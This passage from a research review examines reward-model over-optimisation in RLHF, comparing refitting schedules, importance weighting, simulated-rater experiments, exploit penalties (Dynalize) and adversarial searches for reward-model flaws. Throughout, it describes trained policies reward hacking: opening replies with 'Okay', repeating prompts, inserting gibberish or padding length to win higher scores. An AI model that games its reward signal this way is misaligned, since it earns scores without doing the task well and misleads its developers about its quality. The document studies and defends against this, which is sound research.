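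In the "Okay" example, the word's starting share is again 1%. With β at 0.1, raising the bonus from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the share from 36% to 60%. With β at 0.0001, the value Wolf and colleagues used, a bonus of 0.001 puts the word in 99.6% of replies, and a penalty of 0.001 nearly eliminates it. The share's steepest response to the bonus is proportional to 1/β, so a strong penalty (a large β) makes convergence more plausible, but it also holds back real improvements.

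The KL penalty may therefore have a benefit that does not appear in single runs. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping earlier. Across several rounds, stopping earlier may itself help, because it limits how far the policy moves in response to each new reward model. Training for only a few steps in each round would have the same effect.

### Reweighting the old labels

New labels are expensive, so it matters how much refitting on the old ones could help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) begins by explaining why a reward model can fail even with unlimited labels on the old policy's responses.

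Suppose answers are best at 200 words and get worse the further they are from that length, but the reward model can only give a fixed bonus or penalty per word. If the original policy writes about 100 words, raters prefer its longer answers, and the best fit is a bonus. More labels from that policy only make the estimate of the bonus more precise. Training then pushes the policy to 300 words, where raters prefer shorter answers and the best fit would be a penalty.

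Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent because it does not approach the right value for the current policy, however much data it uses. The problem arises because the reward model has the wrong form. A model that could represent the raters' preferences exactly would learn both halves of the pattern if it had unlimited labels. Ackermann and colleagues assume that real reward models generally cannot represent those preferences exactly.

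The example also counts against keeping every old label after a refit. If half the labels come from answers of about 100 words and half from answers of about 300, the bonus and the penalty cancel out, and the reward model neither rewards nor penalizes added length at 100 words or at 300.

The remedy of Ackermann and colleagues is importance weighting, which makes a label count for more if the current policy is more likely to write the two responses in it. With π₀ as the original policy and π as the current one, the weight of a label on responses A and B is

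w = [π(A) × π(B)] / [π₀(A) × π₀(B)]

If the current policy is twice as likely to write A and three times as likely to write B as the policy that generated them, the label comparing A and B counts six times. With unlimited existing labels, the reweighted fit gives the best available reward model for the current policy without any new labeling.

When labels are limited, a few large weights can dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to the largest weight and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight grows tenfold, keeping the bound the same therefore requires about a hundred times as many labels.

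Weights for text become enormous. If every token in two 106-token responses becomes 10% more likely, the pair's weight is about 600 million. In their language-model experiments, the researchers therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 600 million into 1.02. A further adjustment kept every weight below about 1.003. Weights could fall further than they could rise, but even a pair that had become e^100 times less likely kept about 90% of its original weight.

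### What the reweighting experiments found

Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label about 278,000 pairs. They refitted the policy's reward model on the same pairs after every 100,000 training samples. The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models.

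| Task | Policy | Fixed reward model | Reweighted, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia, 1 billion | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both rater and judge on the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

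It is less clear that the reweighting caused the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty to measure each round's distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison on summaries, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. Changing the penalty while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. The comparison did not include a reward model retrained without weights, so the rest of the gain might come from switching to a reward model with different errors. This is a serious possibility because the weights were so close to equal.

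The experiments also contradict the prediction that more frequent refits always help. Longer stretches between refits gave better final scores, and refitting every 10,000 samples did much worse than refitting every 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the cause is the training algorithm's estimate of expected reward, which they reset whenever they switched reward models and which was inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples. Gao and colleagues' formula does not account for such effects. Adding rounds at the longer interval helped for a time, raising the win rate from 68.6% with two rounds to 71.7% with three, 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five.

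Reweighting cannot correct an exploit that is missing from the old labeled data. If the original policy used a phrase in one response in a million, the 278,000 pairs would contain it about 0.5 times on average. A policy can still learn to use that phrase constantly, and only labels on its new responses would then show what raters think of it.

### Anticipating the adversary's reply

Refitting corrects an exploit after the policy has found it. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to correct for evasion in advance. They treated spam filtering as a game in which disguising a message reduces what the spammer gains from it, and the filter's designer works out which disguises are still worthwhile for the spammer.

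The original filter was a naive Bayes classifier. It gives every word a score according to how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks a message whose total is above a threshold. The game then has two moves:

1. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that brings a message below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than getting the message through is worth.
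2. The designer calculates, for each incoming message, which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into it. The new filter adds up the probabilities of those originals and uses the total as the probability that spam would look like this.

A message with just enough harmless words to pass the old filter becomes suspicious, because disguised spam would look like that. The designer can work this out without seeing any examples of disguised spam.

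Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They simulated spammers who could add at most 20 words, add words totaling at most 200 characters, or replace at most 20 words with synonyms. The table gives the number of spam messages that got through when the designer considered blocking a legitimate message ten times as bad as missing spam.

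| Spammer's method | Original filter | Anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not applicable |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, with a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Added words got every spam message past the original filter. The anticipating filter missed only as many spam messages as the original had before the attack, and it blocked no legitimate mail. It did worse against synonyms, missing 164 spam messages and blocking one legitimate message. When the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was 1,000 instead of ten, it missed 164 spam messages disguised with added words and 229 disguised with synonyms.

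These results rest on favorable assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs and gains, the designer has untouched training data, and the spammer believes that the original filter is still in use. The spammer therefore disguises messages to get past the original filter, not the new one. A policy in RLHF trains directly against the current reward model, so it would adapt to the reward model refitted to anticipate it rather than to the previous one.

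A developer of reward models has one advantage over the designer of a spam filter. The developer can train a policy against a new reward model, see which exploits it finds, and discard the policy before release. A round that ends with restarting the policy in effect does this. The developer still needs labels for the policy's responses, because a response altered to score higher may really be better. Dalvi and colleagues knew the correct label of every altered message, since disguised spam is still spam.

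Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue over repeated rounds. In each round, the spammer learned an approximation of the current filter from its decisions and disguised messages to get past that approximation, and the designer then adapted again. The anticipating filter outperformed the plain one in every round, but when the spammer could add words, the two sides never reached an equilibrium and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

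The cause was how the filter scored individual words. Words that looked harmless in one round became common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as harmless and the spammer stopped using them. Little spam then contained those words, so the filter after that treated them as harmless again. Each new approximation of the filter was based only on the latest round's messages. A reward model refitted only on the newest labels could stop penalizing an old exploit in the same way, which is a reason to keep some labels from the rounds in which the policy used it.

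## Experiments on refitting with simulated raters

The mathematical models lead to different conclusions because their assumptions about what a refit restores differ. Experiments that replace the human raters with a gold reward model can measure what a refit restores.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of refitting with simulated raters and small models, varying which labels, reward models and policies each round kept from earlier ones. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a policy about 20 times as large and varied how often they refitted the reward model.

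### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf and colleagues trained a policy with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 million or 160 million. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for testing RLHF methods. They ran most designs with eight random seeds, but used four for the design that refitted on only the newest labels and restarted the policy each round.

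Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 held-out instructions with both the current reward model and the gold model. This required about 40,000 gold scores per round, compared with 1,000 labels for the refit. With human raters, measuring quality this closely would cost far more than refitting.

In the most successful design, the reward model was trained on all the labels collected so far, and the policy restarted from its original checkpoint each round. The gap between the two average scores narrowed every round. The gold score at a given KL divergence also rose, so the improvement did not come only from the policy moving less. In round 1, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. In round 4, it stayed above zero even at high divergences, whether the reward model was trained on all the labels, a sample of them or only the newest.

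This design passes the round-to-round and gap tests but not the within-round test, because some over-optimisation remained in round 4 under every design the researchers tried. Over-optimisation had generally decreased from round to round, and they describe what remained as small.

The gains also shrank, and most designs improved little after round 3, whereas Gao and colleagues assumed an equal gain each time in their prediction for repeated refits. The slowdown may reflect the training setup rather than refitting starting to fail, because a policy that restarts each round and trains for the same 6,000 steps can improve only so much, however good its reward model is. Four rounds are also too few to tell whether quality would level off or eventually decline.

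### Errors that average scores hide

A reward model can match the gold model's average score and still overrate some responses and underrate others. The average, like held-out accuracy, can fail to reflect the errors that a policy exploits.

Wolf and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions of scores, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They first rescaled each model's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 to make them comparable. If g and g′ are two gold scores, and s and s′ are two scores from the reward model, then

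MMD² = average k(g, g′) + average k(s, s′) − 2 × average k(g, s)

Here k measures how close two scores are. It is 1 if they are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. If both models' scores have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Suppose one response in ten is gibberish. The gold model scores these responses −3 and all the others 0.33. The reward model doesn't detect the gibberish, and scores half of the responses −1 and the other half 1. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so comparing means and variances doesn't reveal the problem. But the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) between the two sets is about 0.28 with the kernel k(u, v) = e^(−(u − v)²/2).

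In every round, the MMD fell at first and then rose again at high KL divergence, most steeply in round 1. This pattern makes sense because, from round 2 onwards, the newest labels cover responses that the policy generated at the end of the previous round. A restarted policy first moves towards responses like these, which the reward model has learned to score, and then beyond them. The refit extends the region in which the reward model is reliable, but the policy can still leave that region before the round ends.

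The MMD does not depend on which response got which score, so a low MMD is not enough to show that a reward model is good. If the scores are symmetric around zero, a reward model that ranked every response in reverse would have an MMD of zero. In round 4, the design that used only the newest labels had a consistently low MMD but lower gold scores than the design that used all the labels.

### Which labels to keep

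Keeping all the labels gave the best gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and the advantage was already visible in round 2. But it also gave the reward model more data, with 4,000 labels by round 4 compared with 1,000 in the designs that used only the newest labels or a fixed-size sample. This difference could matter a great deal, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 labels did little better than chance.

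The fixed-size sample mixed labels from every round but kept the total at 1,000, and it did only slightly better than the newest 1,000 labels. Most of the benefit of keeping every label therefore probably came from having more labels rather than from mixing old and new ones. Allowing repeated prompts in the sample also made little difference.

The design with only the newest labels gives the clearest evidence that refitting itself helps. Its reward model started from the same checkpoint and learned from 1,000 labels in every round, yet the policy did much better in round 4 than in round 1. Labels on newer responses can explain this improvement, since the number of labels stayed the same.

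Wolf and colleagues did not test a reward model fitted to 4,000 labels all on the original policy's outputs, so it is unclear how much of the best design's gain a developer could have obtained by collecting more labels at the start.

Keeping old reward models worked less well than keeping old labels. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging either the scores or the parameters of all the models so far worked about as well as using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to matching the design that kept all the labels. Both methods reduce the computation needed for fitting, but they require up to four models to score every response during policy training.

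Which responses the labels compare also matters. Once nearly all of a policy's responses share a habit, comparing them only with each other provides almost no evidence about that habit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reduced this problem by comparing the current policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Its experiments used simulated control tasks rather than text, and started from hand-written reward functions. A reward for average speed, for example, can teach self-driving cars to block motorway on-ramps, because the traffic already on the motorway then moves faster.

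In each round, the researchers trained a policy on the current reward function, collected simulated labels on the paired behaviours, and used all the labels so far to fit a correction to the reward function. If the original reward function had ranked a pair wrongly, the fitting method favoured lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one. The method matched or beat every alternative they tested, and needed substantially fewer labels to produce good policies. These results concern the policies that training produced, so they do not show whether quality fell during a round.

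The same kind of pairing could help with text. If 1% of the original policy's replies open with "Okay" and all of the current policy's do, pairing one reply from each gives 990 useful pairs in 1,000, compared with none when both replies come from the current policy.

### Restarting the policy or continuing

No alternative that Wolf and colleagues tried beat restarting the policy from its original checkpoint. When they continued from the end of the previous round instead, the policy over-optimised again in round 2 and did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. With the same way of choosing labels, a policy that restarted improved in every round. (The researchers also state that the final round was the best for every method, which is hard to square with these runs.)

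So refitting can improve the reward model without correcting a policy that has already learned bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that long training had narrowed the range of the policy's responses. A new reward model can favour better responses only if the policy still produces some.

Starting each round from a weighted average of the policy's earlier and later parameters worked better. These policies improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward models, but the runs that had over-optimised most severely did not recover. A developer who wants to keep a policy's progress between rounds therefore has a strong reason to stop each round early. These experiments used a very weak KL penalty, so they may exaggerate the danger of over-optimisation for developers who use a stronger one.

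Restarting requires a reward model that can still guide a policy through the early stages of training. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by refitting a reward model alongside one policy, freezing the reward model, and then using it to train a new policy from random parameters.

One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The researchers used the task's known reward function to generate the preference labels and measure true quality. Each run used 2,000 labels over 50 rounds. They varied total policy training from 1 million to 8 million steps, or from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. For each setting, they ran the process ten times and trained five new policies on each resulting reward model.

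More training between refits produced a better original policy, but new policies trained on the resulting reward model did worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the original policy soon ran well, so most of the labels compared one good run with another. The reward model was therefore trained on few examples of the poor and middling behaviour that a new policy goes through as it learns.

A reward model like this can pass all three tests as long as the original policy carries over, because the tests only measure quality on responses that the policy currently produces. The problem appears when training starts again or another developer reuses the reward model.

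The restarts in Wolf and colleagues' experiments were a milder version of this check, because their policy returned to a competent checkpoint rather than to random parameters. Their best design also kept the labels from round 1, which were a quarter of the total by round 4. In the HalfCheetah runs, labels from the first of the 50 rounds were only about 2% of the total. Keeping all the labels may not be enough when such a small share of them covers early behaviour.

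On a small grid, where the policy only had to reach one corner, more training between refits did not noticeably harm new policies. On a larger grid with two rooms, new policies trained on a single reward model performed erratically, and some scored close to zero. New policies trained on the average of five reward models all did at least as well as the original policy. The original policy performed about the same with one reward model as with five, so measuring only its performance would have missed this difference.

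### How often to refit

Asghari and colleagues compared schedules on a larger scale, using a 9-billion-parameter policy from Google's Gemma family. Their simulated rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human preferences. It chose between responses at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, so it sometimes picked the response it scored lower.

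| Schedule | Labels between refits | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No refits | Fitted once, to all the labels | Trained once |
| Periodic | 25,600 (400 batches of 64) | Starts again each time, with all labels so far | Restarts each time |
| Online | 64 | Continues | Continues |

The periodic schedule combined the two choices that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, keeping all the labels and restarting the policy. With 200,000 labels, it fitted a reward model about eight times, while the online schedule updated its reward model about 3,000 times.

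The researchers measured how often the simulated rater preferred the trained policy's answer to the original policy's on 1,000 held-out prompts. Both refitting schedules did much better than the fixed one with the same number of labels. Matching the label counts fills part of the gap left by the smaller experiments. The fixed schedule also had the benefit of early stopping, since the researchers saved the policy at regular intervals during training and kept the best version.

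The within-round test cannot be applied to the fixed or periodic schedule, because both kept only the best version of each policy. Quality could have fallen late in every round without affecting the reported results. The gap test cannot be applied either, because the results compare only the rater's preferences, not the reward model's scores.

Asghari and colleagues state that periodic refitting helps more as the interval shrinks, but they report results for only one periodic interval. The claim is plausible, but comparing the periodic schedule with the online one does not isolate the effect of the interval. The online schedule refits 400 times as often, and it also carries over both models and trains the policy on different pairs of responses.

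Ackermann and colleagues' policies did better with longer intervals between refits, but their refits added no new labels, and each one disrupted the training algorithm's estimate of expected reward. Asghari and colleagues' policy updates compare two responses directly and need no such estimate. Short intervals are more likely to help if each refit adds new labels and switching reward models disrupts training little.

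The HalfCheetah results add a separate reason for short intervals if the reward model will later have to train another policy.

### The collapse of online training

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online training methods improve for some number of batches and then "tank", meaning that their win rates drop sharply. Reverting to a version from before the drop avoided the worst of it, and lowering the learning rate delayed it, but both gave worse results than the remedy the researchers chose.

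That remedy was a small change to the learning signal. In a pair of responses, each response gets the signal

P − 1/2 + c

where P is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer it to the other response, and c is a small positive constant. A positive signal makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If P is 0.7 for the better response, the signals without the constant are 0.2 and −0.2. If c is 0.05 (a made-up value), they become 0.25 and −0.15.

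The constant makes training put slightly more weight on encouraging the policy's responses than on discouraging them, whereas without it the signals for a pair add up to zero. This may help because making one response less likely makes others more likely, and some of those may be worse than any in the reward model's training data. The experiments show that the constant prevents the collapse, but they do not establish why.

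Asghari and colleagues do not show that the collapse came from the policy exploiting its reward model. With exploitation, the reward model's score would keep rising while the win rate fell. If both fell together, unstable training would be the more likely cause, but they do not report the score during the collapse. The remedy changed how the policy learned from the scores without changing the reward model's training rule, which points towards instability, though a gentler update could also keep a policy away from exploits.

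Whatever the cause, online training without the constant fails the round-to-round test. Training with the constant avoided the collapse, so it passes, at least in these experiments. The within-round test adds almost no information here because each round contains only two policy updates.

This result also qualifies the case for restarting. The online policy continued through thousands of refits, whereas Wolf and colleagues' policy failed to recover after two rounds, possibly because a policy can go badly wrong in 6,000 steps against one reward model but can hardly do so in two steps. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

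### How many labels refitting saves

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* reports that one version of online training needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a fixed schedule with 200,000. That version refitted often but also chose which responses to label, so frequent refitting may not explain the whole difference.

For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, then predicted which response in each pair a rater would prefer. The researchers labelled the pair on which these predictions varied most. For example, when a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." would show which answer is right, while a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would show almost nothing.

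Online training with randomly chosen pairs also beat the fixed schedule, but by less, so the tenfold saving came from both frequent refits and better-chosen labels.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would do the work of a billion under a fixed schedule, a thousandfold saving. This figure is an extrapolation, not a measurement. They fitted the following formula for the win rate w after n labels, with constants a and b for each method:

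w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

The projection extends the fixed schedule's curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels tested. It also uses a formula in which every method eventually wins 100% of the time. If more labels from the original policy stopped helping, as Ackermann and colleagues' theory suggests they can, a fixed schedule might never catch up. If the gains from online training levelled off first, it would save fewer labels than projected.

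### Refitting without new human labels

Researchers have also tried to generate the new labels automatically. In an early attempt, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy in the usual way and refitted its reward model once, on the original human labels plus synthetic ones. They then restarted the policy and trained it against the new reward model.

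To make the synthetic labels, the researchers had the trained policy write ten responses to each prompt and grouped them by meaning. If the largest group contained at least half of the responses, they labelled its highest-scoring member as better than a random response from outside the group. Otherwise they skipped the prompt. The method assumes that the answer a policy gives most often is probably the best one.

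These labels matched a simulated rater's 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, the policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated raters and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human ones. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and the improvement with human raters could easily be due to chance.

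A second version added no synthetic labels. It trained the reward model to find what two responses to the same prompt had in common and ignore superficial differences. Its gains were smaller, with win rates of 49.1% and 56.5%.

Ackermann and colleagues later reimplemented the method with synthetic labels and got worse results. The method did worse than ordinary training in three of four comparisons, including both on summaries, where its win rates were 57.1% and 72.8%, compared with 62.9% and 80.5% for ordinary training. On summaries, however, ordinary training used 300,000 training samples and the method used 200,000. The method therefore narrowly passes the round-to-round test in the original experiments, but there is little reason to expect it to pass elsewhere. Neither study reports the data needed to apply the other two tests to it.

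Agreement among a policy's own responses is a poor way to detect exploits. If a policy has learned to give the same wrong answer to a question most of the time, this method labels that answer as the better one. The preferred responses were also longer, averaging 510 characters compared with 449 for the others, so the labels could reinforce a bias towards length.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a related method that runs for two rounds, each with two policy updates and one reward-model update. It creates new training pairs for the reward model by comparing outputs from different versions of the policy. Training the reward model only on these pairs made it slightly worse, and the researchers combined them with pairs that the original reward model had labelled. Neither kind of pair contains a new outside judgement, so neither can reliably reveal an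 exploit that the original reward model rewards.

### What simulated raters leave out

Simulated raters don't get tired, rush through a batch or change their standards during a project. The simulated rater in Asghari and colleagues' experiments made random mistakes, which tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. But if people consistently prefer a confident wrong answer, collecting more of their labels reinforces that error in the reward model.

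Simulated labels also arrive immediately. An online schedule can collect 64 of them, update both models and continue within the same training run. With human raters, training would have to pause for each batch or continue while the labels were collected. Developers who use human raters have instead refitted weekly.

The most important limitation is that these experiments can miss errors shared by the simulated rater and the reward model. If both overrate long answers, the policy's answers get longer, both scores rise, the gap between them stays small, and the experiment records an improvement. Asghari and colleagues used the same simulated rater to label responses and to judge the results, so their win rates cannot reveal such errors. An independent judge might catch them, as one did in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with ensembles.

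Refitting can make this problem worse. Each refit makes the reward model match the simulated rater more closely, including its mistakes, so the policy then trains on a more accurate copy of those mistakes. The simulated rater is itself a reward model that nobody refits, and it scores responses that are less and less like the ones it was trained on. Researchers could test for this by having people compare policies from successive rounds, which would take a few hundred labels per comparison.

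## Experiments on retraining against exploits already found

In the experiments with simulated raters, each refit used labels on ordinary samples of the policy's responses, whether or not they contained an exploit. A developer who already knows some of the exploits can instead build training pairs in which the response with the exploit always loses. This might permanently remove the flaws in a reward model that has only a few serious ones, but if it has many, the policy may start exploiting others.

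Baldo and colleagues tested this on the counselling policy that came to open most of its replies with "Okay". Its benchmark score fell later in training while its score from the reward model kept rising. To retrain the reward model against the exploits behind this decline, the researchers first needed a list of them.

### Finding exploits during training

The list came from Dynalize, a method the researchers designed to penalise exploits while the policy is still training. At each training step the policy wrote 512 replies, 16 to each of 32 prompts. Dynalize then works as follows:

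1. Every five steps, a large language model called the proposer receives 32 of the latest replies, two to each of 16 prompts. It also receives their scores and a note of which replies scored above the average for their prompt.
2. The proposer looks for flaws in the above-average replies, because those are the ones that training makes more likely. It describes each flaw in a sentence or two, and must find it in replies to at least two prompts.
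3. A second check discards any flaw that the list already covers. At most one new flaw joins the list each time.
4. A smaller language model, the judge, checks every reply against the whole list. Each flaw it finds takes 0.5 off the reward for that reply.
5. A flaw leaves the list when none of the sampled replies shows it any more.

The reward for a reply y to a prompt x is therefore

reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of listed flaws in y)

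The proposer and the list run in the background, so policy training does not wait for them. During 200 training steps on counselling, the list gained 20 flaws, including asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words at length before asking anything, and explaining the science behind a simple exercise.

### Retraining the reward model on the list

Baldo and colleagues turned these findings into about 15,000 new training pairs. Each prompt had at least eight replies from training. From these, they chose a preferred reply that had no listed flaw and that the original reward model had scored in its top quarter, and a rejected reply with at least one listed flaw. They added the new pairs to about 30,000 original ones, trained a new reward model and trained a policy against it.

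Pairs like these can turn the bonus for a habit into a penalty, which ordinary labels of single replies may not do. In the earlier made-up example, "Okay" replies won 60 of 100 pairs. If the developer adds 50 pairs in which the "Okay" reply loses, the word's bonus falls from 0.4 to ln(60/90), or about −0.4.

The new reward model did not prevent over-optimisation. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, so training failed the within-round test both before and after the refit. Baldo and colleagues compare the shapes of the two declines but not their sizes. The refit may have delayed or softened the decline, and their account doesn't show whether the system passes the round-to-round test.

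Accuracy on the usual test pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, but this is weak evidence about the exploits because they may be rare in those pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs built from the listed flaws would have shown whether the new model had learned to penalize those flaws. Without that measurement, the second decline may have occurred because the refit failed to correct the known exploits, or because it corrected them and the policy found others.

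A second run of Dynalize, with the new reward model, listed 15 flaws, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first 20. Some were clearly new. For example, the policy now sometimes ended a conversation with a single word, such as "Night.", or with a generic sign-off. Such replies could be a side effect of the refit. More than half of the original 20 descriptions mention added length, so the rejected replies were probably longer on average, and the new reward model may have learned to favour short ones.

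But the two lists overlap more than that description suggests. Five of the 15 entries on the second list closely match entries on the first. Two are about asking several questions at once, two are about repeating the patient's words, and one is about explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion. About four more are similar to entries on the first list, such as one about offering a menu of possible answers. The refit therefore seems to have left some known exploits in place and opened the way to new ones.

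Differences between the lists are also weak evidence that the exploits changed. Baldo and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which the policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. The original reward model scored each reply in the context of the earlier ones, so it could penalise a habit that only becomes annoying through repetition. The policy over-optimised anyway, and the 13 flaws Dynalize listed only partly overlapped with those from the first run. The lists differed even though the reward model was the same, perhaps because the task had changed, or because the proposer sampled different replies and described them differently.

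### How much the retraining test can show

Baldo and colleagues refitted a proprietary reward model once, for one task, using one company's private conversations. Other researchers cannot repeat the test on the same data, and a single refit cannot show whether a second or third would have had fewer exploits to correct.

The choice of pairs may also have worked against the refit. No psychologist labelled the new pairs. The judge flagged replies that had a listed flaw, and the original reward model's scores determined which of the others were good enough to be the preferred reply. An exploit that was not on the list but that the original model scored highly would therefore be more common among the preferred replies.

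Suppose an unlisted exploit appears in 30% of the preferred replies and 15% of the rejected ones. If these are independent, only the preferred reply has the exploit in 25.5% of pairs, and only the rejected reply has it in 10.5%. A reward model fitted to the new pairs alone would give the exploit a bonus of ln(25.5/10.5), or about 0.9, so the refit would strengthen an exploit that nobody had noticed. Fresh human labels would avoid this particular defect, because psychologists could mark a reply down for a flaw that was not on any list.

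The experiment is therefore good evidence that one refit on known exploits with automatically generated labels is not enough, but much weaker evidence about repeated refits with human labels.

### Penalties instead of a refit

Baldo and colleagues propose leaving the reward model unchanged and relying on the penalties. They compared training with and without the penalties for two policies, one that did counselling and one that wrote short stories. The counselling benchmark is scored from 1 to 6 and the story benchmark from 0 to 100.

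| Task | Reward | Peak | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and removed most of the decline after it. In counselling, the policy lost 0.12 points between the peak and step 200, compared with 0.32 without penalties. The peak is the highest of many noisy measurements, so some of that 0.12 may be chance, and it is unclear whether this run fails the within-round test. Penalties also improved the results with the retrained reward model and in the longer conversations.

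About half of the advantage in counselling came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which covers whether replies sound natural and free of templates. On that criterion, the policy averaged 3.66 late in training with penalties and 2.52 without. Scores on the other four differed by 0.19 to 0.35. The penalties thus helped style most, and most of the listed flaws also concern style.

The model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmark, so its scores could have favoured the penalised policy. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same conversations. Late in training, the penalised policy's advantage was 0.45 points with the original judge and 0.46 and 0.64 with the other two. No clinicians rated the conversations, so flaws that all three models fail to detect would not show up in the ratings.

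Under the penalties, rare exploits disappeared within a few steps and left the list, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end of training. On held-out prompts, replies from the policy trained without penalties contained more than four listed flaws on average, compared with fewer than two for the policy trained with them. The judge that counted these flaws also applied the penalties during training, so the real difference could be smaller if the policy had learned to write flaws that this judge misses.

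Exploits may persist partly because the penalty is fixed. It outweighs a bonus of 0.4, but an exploit that earns 0.8 in certain conversations still increases the total reward there.

The list also kept growing. In counselling, it gained six new flaws in the first 50 steps, then five, three and six in the next three stretches of 50, with no sign that the supply was running out. Some of the growth was repetition, however. Five of the 20 entries, added between steps 25 and 177, describe unrequested explanations of how a technique works or why a symptom matters. Either the duplicate check was too lenient, or the policy produced versions of the habit that the existing wording did not cover.

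Removing penalties also has a risk. In the story run, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and had to be restored, with new wording, at step 45. A system that stops guarding against an exploit once it disappears may have to discover it again, as did the simulated spam filter that kept changing its treatment of harmless words.

Like refitting, Dynalize can act only after an exploit has appeared. The share of replies opening with "Okay" rose just as it had without penalties until a penalty explicitly covered such openings. But Dynalize responds much faster than a refit, because a new penalty takes effect within the same training run.

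### Searching for exploits in advance

Baldo and colleagues worked with exploits that a policy found in ordinary training. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a separate policy to search for exploits (*Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, 2025). They rewarded this policy for responses that the target reward model scored above the starting policy's average but a second reward model scored very low.

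The researchers kept the responses on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each one with an above-average response from the starting policy and labelled the response from the attack as worse. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original labels, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked that model. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and more rounds helped little.

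The labels depend on the assumption that responses with strong disagreement are bad. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the attacking policy's responses. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable substitute for a rater in extreme cases, but a poor one for the responses a policy normally writes.

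The attack exposed severe flaws in leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human annotators compared the attacking responses with ordinary ones and confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the reward model.

Retraining on such responses delayed over-optimisation. In experiments with real preference data, policies with 8 billion parameters stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models. In the simulated experiments, which used three random seeds, the policies' peak quality improved only slightly. Retraining would therefore mainly help developers who cannot tell when to stop training, by giving them more room for error. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for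 standard training.

The new model was clearly harder to exploit, but accuracy on a standard benchmark for reward models rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The refit in the counselling experiment may therefore have had an effect even though accuracy there stayed flat.

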